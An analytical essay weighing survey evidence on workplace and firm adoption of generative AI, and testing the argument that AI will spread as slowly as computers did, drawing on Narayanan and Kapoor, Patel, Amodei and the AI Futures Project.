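*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use task by task. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, workers saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database. They marked the tasks they regularly did, then those for which they regularly used AI. The economists call AI use "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. In two-fifths of all tasks, more than 20% of the people who did the task used AI for it, and no task passed 70%. The share of workers using AI reached 50%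 in under 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

People doing nearly the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning explains some of this. It takes a worker time to learn to use AI for one task where it clearly helps, but applying it to others then takes little extra effort. In their data, experienced users used AI for more tasks, and people whose main tasks suited AI were more likely to use it for their remaining tasks too. If learning is the cause, people should use AI more as they gain experience. But some workers may simply like new tools more than others. That would produce much of the same pattern without implying that the rest will catch up.

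Clerical workers are a notable exception to the similarity between AI and computer adoption. They were among the first to use computers in large numbers, but they use AI less than researchers predicted from the content of their jobs. The economists suggest that limited technical skills and privacy rules may hold them back.

The same surveys provide an estimate of the share of all working time in which people use AI. Respondents choose ranges of days and minutes, so each answer gives a lower and an upper bound. Take someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour each time:

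lower bound: 2 days × 0.25 hours / 40 hours = 1.3% of working time

upper bound: 4 days × 1 hour / 40 hours = 10%

The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, uses the midpoint of the bounds, here about 5.6%, and counts non-users as zero. The February 2025 version of the paper gave bounds of 1.3% and 5.4% for all workers in late 2024, and the October revision raised the upper bound to about 7%.

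The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives more recent figures:

| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The FRED Blog reads the figures as showing that more people use AI and that existing users rely on it more. The figures support both points. If users and non-users work similar hours, dividing hours by users suggests that a weekly user spent about 14.5% of working time with AI at the start and 16% at the end. Additional users therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth in hours, and heavier use per person accounts for the rest.

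The figure for hours saved depends on workers' own guesses about how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 53 minutes, averaged over all workers. Bick and colleagues warn that workers may spend the saved time on breaks instead of producing more, especially if their employer doesn't know they use AI.

### Why firms report less use than workers

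The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% of firms with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. The share immediately rose to 17%, mostly because of the new wording, and reached 24% by October 2026.

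Even the latest figure is about half the share of workers who use AI. One reason is that each firm counts once, whatever its size. Suppose one firm has 82 employees and nine others have two each. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff do, then 10% of firms but 41% of workers use it. Employees can also use a free program without telling anyone, so the manager who fills in the form may not know. The old question also left out some uses that workers would report, such as writing an internal email.

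Using payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company, Epoch AI found in 2025 that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products, after adjusting for the mix of industries. This was about four times the Census Bureau's figure. But Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers probably adopt new technology faster than most firms, so the Census Bureau's survey is a better guide to the typical firm.

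Esposito and Zhang note that the 24% of firms using AI in 2026 is close to the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984. It is fairer to compare firms with workplaces than with workers. If the share of workplaces with a PC grew steadily between Gartner's figures for 1984 and 1989, it passed 24% in about 1987, between five and six years after the IBM PC. Firms reached 24% for AI just under four years after ChatGPT. AI's lead is therefore much smaller among firms than among workers. A firm can also count as an AI user without buying anything.

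### Surveys that disagree

In November 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monitor *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compared recent surveys of AI use at work. Surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues showed shares rising towards 50%, while one by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues showed a fall. The lab notes that such surveys differ in sample size, in the people they represent and in how the question is asked.

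A single fall can be due to sampling error. Bick and colleagues' series dropped by 2.3 points in late 2024, about the largest change that chance would normally produce between two samples of some 3,500 workers, and then rose for six quarters in a row. Since two of the three surveys still show a rise, adoption is more likely growing than falling. But a real fall is more plausible for AI than it would have been for PCs, because a worker who tries a free program and finds it unhelpful can easily stop, whereas a firm that had bought a PC had a reason to keep using it.

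Survey results on how often people use AI also conflict. Epoch AI reports that Pew found almost no change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with AI. But Gallup found that the share of employees using it at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. In the Stanford monitor's data, nearly 90% of people who used generative AI for any purpose in 2026 used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day.

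Senior executives expect AI to spread little further. In a survey of firms in seven countries from May to July 2026, also included in the monitor, firms in most countries expected to use generative AI less over the next three years. American, British and German firms forecast the largest declines. Firms did expect to use other kinds of AI more, such as robots and data analysis, but on balance only 4% expected to go from using no AI to using some. Executives may be poor judges of generative AI in particular, since much of its use at work began with employees acting on their own.

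## The argument that AI will spread as slowly as computers did, premise by premise

Generative AI reached nearly half of American workers in under four years, but they use it for only a small part of their working time. Some researchers expect the step from light use to large economic effects to take decades, as it did with computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy through the same slow steps as electricity and the internet, not because they think it is unimportant.

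### How its holders make the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from three later steps: turning methods into products, getting people to use the products, and adapting organisations and laws to them. Each step has its own limits on speed. The table is adapted from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk on their essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
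|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI editor for programmers | Trials with professionals | AI that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Services tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

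Progress at one stage may mean little for the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, but preparing a court filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about the right answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI research speeds up without limit, because the later steps would still take just as long. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they tell readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. The trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argued in February 2026 that AI may speed up its own development without making people and institutions adopt it any faster, according to *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026).

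As an argument from the history of computers, this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers took decades to change work.
2. The main causes were cost, scarce skills and the need to reorganise.
3. AI faces the same obstacles.
4. Nothing about AI removes those obstacles much faster.
5. So AI's large economic effects will also take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not divide the argument into these four premises, and they rely more on the example of electricity than on computers. But anyone who argues from the history of computers that AI will spread slowly needs something like all four.

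### Whether computers took decades, and why

The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison in which computers took 15 years to show up in the data. That is close to the 14 years between the IBM PC and the productivity revival of the mid-1990s. Counting from UNIVAC I gives 44 years. If AI took as long, starting from ChatGPT, its productivity revival would begin around 2037 on the shorter count and around 2067 on the longer one, and people who say "decades" could mean either.

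By the late 1960s, less than twenty years after UNIVAC I, computers already did most of the routine accounting at large American companies. The premise is therefore true of national productivity and most office jobs, but not of every department. Only better historical evidence could overturn the premise, such as company records showing large gains in office productivity long before 1995 that the official statistics missed.

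The list of causes is easier to challenge, because it leaves out the limits of the machines themselves. Such limits slowed the spread of steam power. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but steamships and locomotives came about a century later. The early engines were too heavy to move themselves, burned too much fuel, and produced a back-and-forth motion that suited pumps better than wheels. Computers had similar limits, and training and reorganisation could not have put a mainframe on every desk in 1960. If much of the delay came from immature machines, we can infer less from it about a technology that improves faster.

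But the immaturity of the machines can't explain why most factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, or why companies with experienced programmers took years to move off their mainframes.

Studying firms that keep using the same AI model may separate the two causes. If their gains grow year after year, they are still learning how to use it, and better models alone would not have brought those gains much sooner. If gains come only when a better model arrives, the technology was the limit. But AI companies replace their models so often that few firms will keep one long enough for this test.

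### Cheap to try, expensive to supply

Cost looks like the weakest part of the comparison, since people can usually try AI for nothing.

However, much of the cost has moved to the supplier. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, both in the buildings and in the chips and other equipment inside them. The prices of direct inputs such as memory chips have risen too. By contrast, the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by about 19% a year between 1957 and 1983. The price of a fixed amount of AI work may still fall if models need less computing, but higher input prices make it more expensive for suppliers to expand.

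They also need to sell much more. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* puts planned spending on AI infrastructure at about $5 trillion up to 2030, and the revenue needed to justify it at about $650 billion a year. According to *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year by mid-2026. That is about 7% of the revenue needed. Other companies sell AI too, but the industry as a whole would still have to grow a lot.

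In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why his company doesn't build for the fastest growth it can imagine (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would reach about $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the computing for 2027 long before it knew whether the customers would come. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only about $250 billion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year, the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

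Slow adoption and scarce hardware can therefore reinforce each other. When suppliers are unsure how fast customers will adopt AI, they order less computing capacity, which later limits how much customers can use AI.

So far, neither has prevented very fast growth. *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* puts the growth of global AI capacity at roughly tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. The number of American mainframes grew 90-fold in the ten years from 1955 to 1965, though that count doesn't reflect improvements in each machine.

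The price of using AI for a fixed task would show whether cost is holding AI back. Hardware is a constraint if suppliers raise that price or ration heavy users while customers are asking for more. If the price keeps falling and firms still do little with AI, the obstacle is something other than cost.

### Skills, reorganisation and the cost of mistakes

AI companies provide some of the best evidence that AI faces the same obstacles computers did. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can complete alone doubles every four to seven months. But he also thinks firms must first pay to reorganise their data and give the models the right background (Zhao Ying 2026, in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn). Large companies often keep data behind internal barriers, so even a capable model may not have access to the data it needs.

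This is close to what Bresnahan and Greenstein called co-invention, and firms seem to be at an early stage of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of American firms around the start of 2026, finds that 57% of those using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Someone also still has to say exactly what the AI should do. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors point out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write. General Electric's programmers faced a similar problem in 1954, when they had to spell out payroll rules that clerks had applied from experience.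 Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down, so neither a program nor an AI model can simply read it.

The part of a job that AI leaves to people also limits the gain. Amodei has made this point himself with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

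speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (1 - p + p/s)

If AI does half of a job instantly, the whole job goes at most twice as fast, and if it does 90% instantly, at most ten times as fast. The same limit applies to organisations. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI removes the one year spent designing the molecule, patients still wait nine years.

Bottlenecks like these change forecasts substantially. Anthropic first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which its model failed, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI could not speed up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The failure rates came from conversations in November 2025, and newer models presumably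 fail less often, but a better model doesn't automatically remove the bottlenecks.

Where mistakes could do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing and regulation to slow AI further. They describe a program that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, that was a strong clue that the doctor suspected sepsis, but a prediction is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects it.

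Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, known for the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such cases describe the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. They note that a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors before it could use a sepsis program, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

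Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a very different impression of doctors' use of AI. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted as a clinical decision, but neither shows doctors handing decisions over to AI.

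Self-driving cars are also evidence against the idea that the boldest always set the pace. Cruise and Uber were less careful than Waymo. Cruise lost its licence and shut down, Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Waymo became the leader. But boldness may be an advantage where mistakes do little harm or are hard to trace to a particular user, as in much office writing and programming. This premise is therefore stronger for hospitals and roads than for ordinary office work.

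Radiology is a useful test of how strong the obstacles to adopting AI are. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections show the profession growing for decades, and he doesn't attribute this to any identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks. His case becomes much stronger if AI matches radiologists for years and hospitals still require one to sign every report. If hospitals and insurers begin to let AI read scans without a doctor's approval, the obstacles are weaker than he believes.

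Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend part of the delay they predict. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman reduces their case to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice that people will make to keep humans in charge and not abandon safety measures. If governments and companies choose otherwise, AI could spread faster even if the obstacles are just as Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

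### Whether capable AI could remove the obstacles itself

Patel thinks sufficiently capable AI could learn a company's procedures for itself. He told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning an excuse people make when a model can't do the job.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Employers pay workers more than $50 trillion a year, even though new employees take months to become useful and some turn out to be bad choices. An AI model could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, share what it learned with its copies, and come with a record the employer had already checked. Patel concludes that if firms don't use AI like an employee, it must lack some ability that employees have.

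He thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He rates models' work on simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, at about seven out of ten, and he can't coach them to improve as he could a person. So he still hires people for those tasks. His argument implies that change will be slow until AI can learn this way, and perhaps very fast afterwards.

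Amodei disagreed with both halves. He thought existing methods might be enough without much learning on the job, since a coding model can read a company's whole codebase before it starts. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code. Amodei also thought the delays in adoption were real. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is easy to set up, but start-ups adopt it many months sooner than large companies, which have to get legal and security approval, persuade managers to pay for it and roll it out to thousands of developers.

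Amodei described the result as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He guessed that AI would match top experts in most fields within one to three years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or five at most. He has an interest in predicting this, and his best evidence comes from programming, where Patel's point about written knowledge applies. But his forecast shows that someone can accept every obstacle on the list and still expect a delay of only a few years.

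Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some obstacles lie outside the AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the slowness to how much data today's AI needs, and says future AI may need far less.

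This is a good answer about learning, but proving that a driver is safe takes time however quickly it learned. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were only as safe as that, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash would be about exp(-n / 100 million). This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, so a company would need to drive about that far without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. That would take a century for a fleet of 100 cars each driving 30,000 miles a year, and one year for a fleet of 10,000. But a regulator may not allow 10,000 cars on the road until the company has shown that they are safe. Companies can shorten the wait by studying minor crashes, which are much more common, though fewer minor crashes may not mean fewer deaths.

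AI could also spread through new companies, even if existing organisations are slow to adopt it. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by Ojha, summarises a January 2026 essay in which Amodei argued that start-ups would help established firms adopt AI and would replace those that still hesitated. Electrification partly supports him, since new factories could use the best layout while old ones kept their shafts and belts. But the old factories survived for decades, and the largest established firms were among the first to buy computers. New firms also need customers, licences and often physical equipment. If firms with very few employees begin taking a large share of insurance, accounting or health care, the argument that AI will take decades to spread will look much weaker.

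Whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own spread depends partly on how capable it becomes, and people disagree about that. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the researchers work. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least 80% of the work they do now, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups. This suggests that the two groups differ more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would expect slow effects even from very capable AI.

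For this reason, some proposed warning signs would not settle the dispute. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest revising long forecasts if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are signs of ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept them without changing their minds. Patel's video editor example provides a better test. An AI model and a person would start the same job on the same day, and the employer would change nothing to suit the AI. If the AI were as useful as the person after six months, the employer would no longer have to do most of the co-invention.

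### Effects before wide use

A technology can matter a great deal while almost nobody has it. ENIAC's first large job, begun in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1952 the United States probably had fewer than 25 electronic computers, most of them doing military or scientific work. Surveys of offices would have found no computers, even though the machines were already helping to develop nuclear weapons.

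The AI Futures Project expects the same of AI. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models, and their staff are already skilled with them, so most of the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply to them. If AI speeds up AI research, its abilities could grow enormously before most firms have reorganised.

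There are signs that AI is speeding up its own development, though the evidence comes largely from AI companies. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models made Anthropic's work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. In November *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Even if the pace did double, that does not show that each improvement will lead to a larger one.

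ENIAC could do little to design its own successor, so its military importance did not directly shorten the wait for office computers, although military money paid for much of the later development. By contrast, if AI can do a large share of AI research, its early use in a few laboratories could change how soon everyone else gets a more capable product.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical designs can't overcome obstacles outside the AI, such as testing, law and the habits of organisations. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI can repeatedly improve itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. In May 2026 they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm, and for misuse they rely on a separate argument about whether defenders can keep up.

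The slow-diffusion argument therefore applies mainly to the ordinary economy. A major cyberattack by a small group using AI, or a weapon designed in one laboratory, would not refute it. The argument would be hard to defend if faster research inside AI companies soon produced large productivity gains at ordinary firms that had barely reorganised. If research at AI companies became several times faster and productivity elsewhere hardly changed for years, the obstacles outside the laboratory would be as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

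### Forecasting from a handful of technologies

Concluding "decades" from these premises also depends on how well a few past technologies predict the next one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. Effects that are gradual at first may still become abnormal later.

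Current economic data is a weak test of whether AI will spread slowly. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has so far had only small effects on employment and productivity, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has older causes. These findings fit the slow view, but most people who expect rapid change would also predict small effects in 2026. *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* reports a comparison popular in San Francisco between AI today and Covid in early 2020, when most places had not yet noticed any effect.

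A rough calculation shows how little three cases can establish. As noted earlier, strong productivity gains took about 81 years to arrive for steam, 38 for electricity and 44 for computers. Suppose such delays follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The three logarithms average 3.94, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The range that should contain the next delay with 95% probability is

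exp(3.94 ± 4.30 × 0.40 × √(1 + 1/3))

The multiplier is as large as 4.30 because the sample has only three cases. The range runs from about 7 years to nearly 380, so the earliest date in it is 2029 if we count from ChatGPT's release.

The same calculation puts the middle estimate at 51 years, with about a 4% chance of a delay under ten years and 9% of one under twenty. So "decades" is still a sensible guess if AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers, but the critics deny that it does. The three cases also aren't independent, since computers needed electricity, and people chose them because they turned out to be important. Newman's list of heavily promoted technologies includes the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers, which have mostly disappointed so far.

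If AI becomes more like a new employee than a new machine, Patel would look at how long new employees take to become useful, usually months, instead of at how long computers took to spread. We can't tell from history which comparison is right, because no earlier technology could learn a job by reading about it and asking questions.

New general-purpose technologies are too rare for the sample to grow much, so the most useful new evidence will come from AI itself. Software is the best place to look first, because programmers can test their results quickly and most of what they need is already in writing. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive, though their tools were much weaker than those of late 2026. If AI has still added little to software companies' output by the early 2030s, industries with more regulation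 and less written knowledge will probably take decades to benefit. If software companies gain quickly and hospitals, banks and builders follow within a few years, AI will have spread faster than the earlier technologies did.
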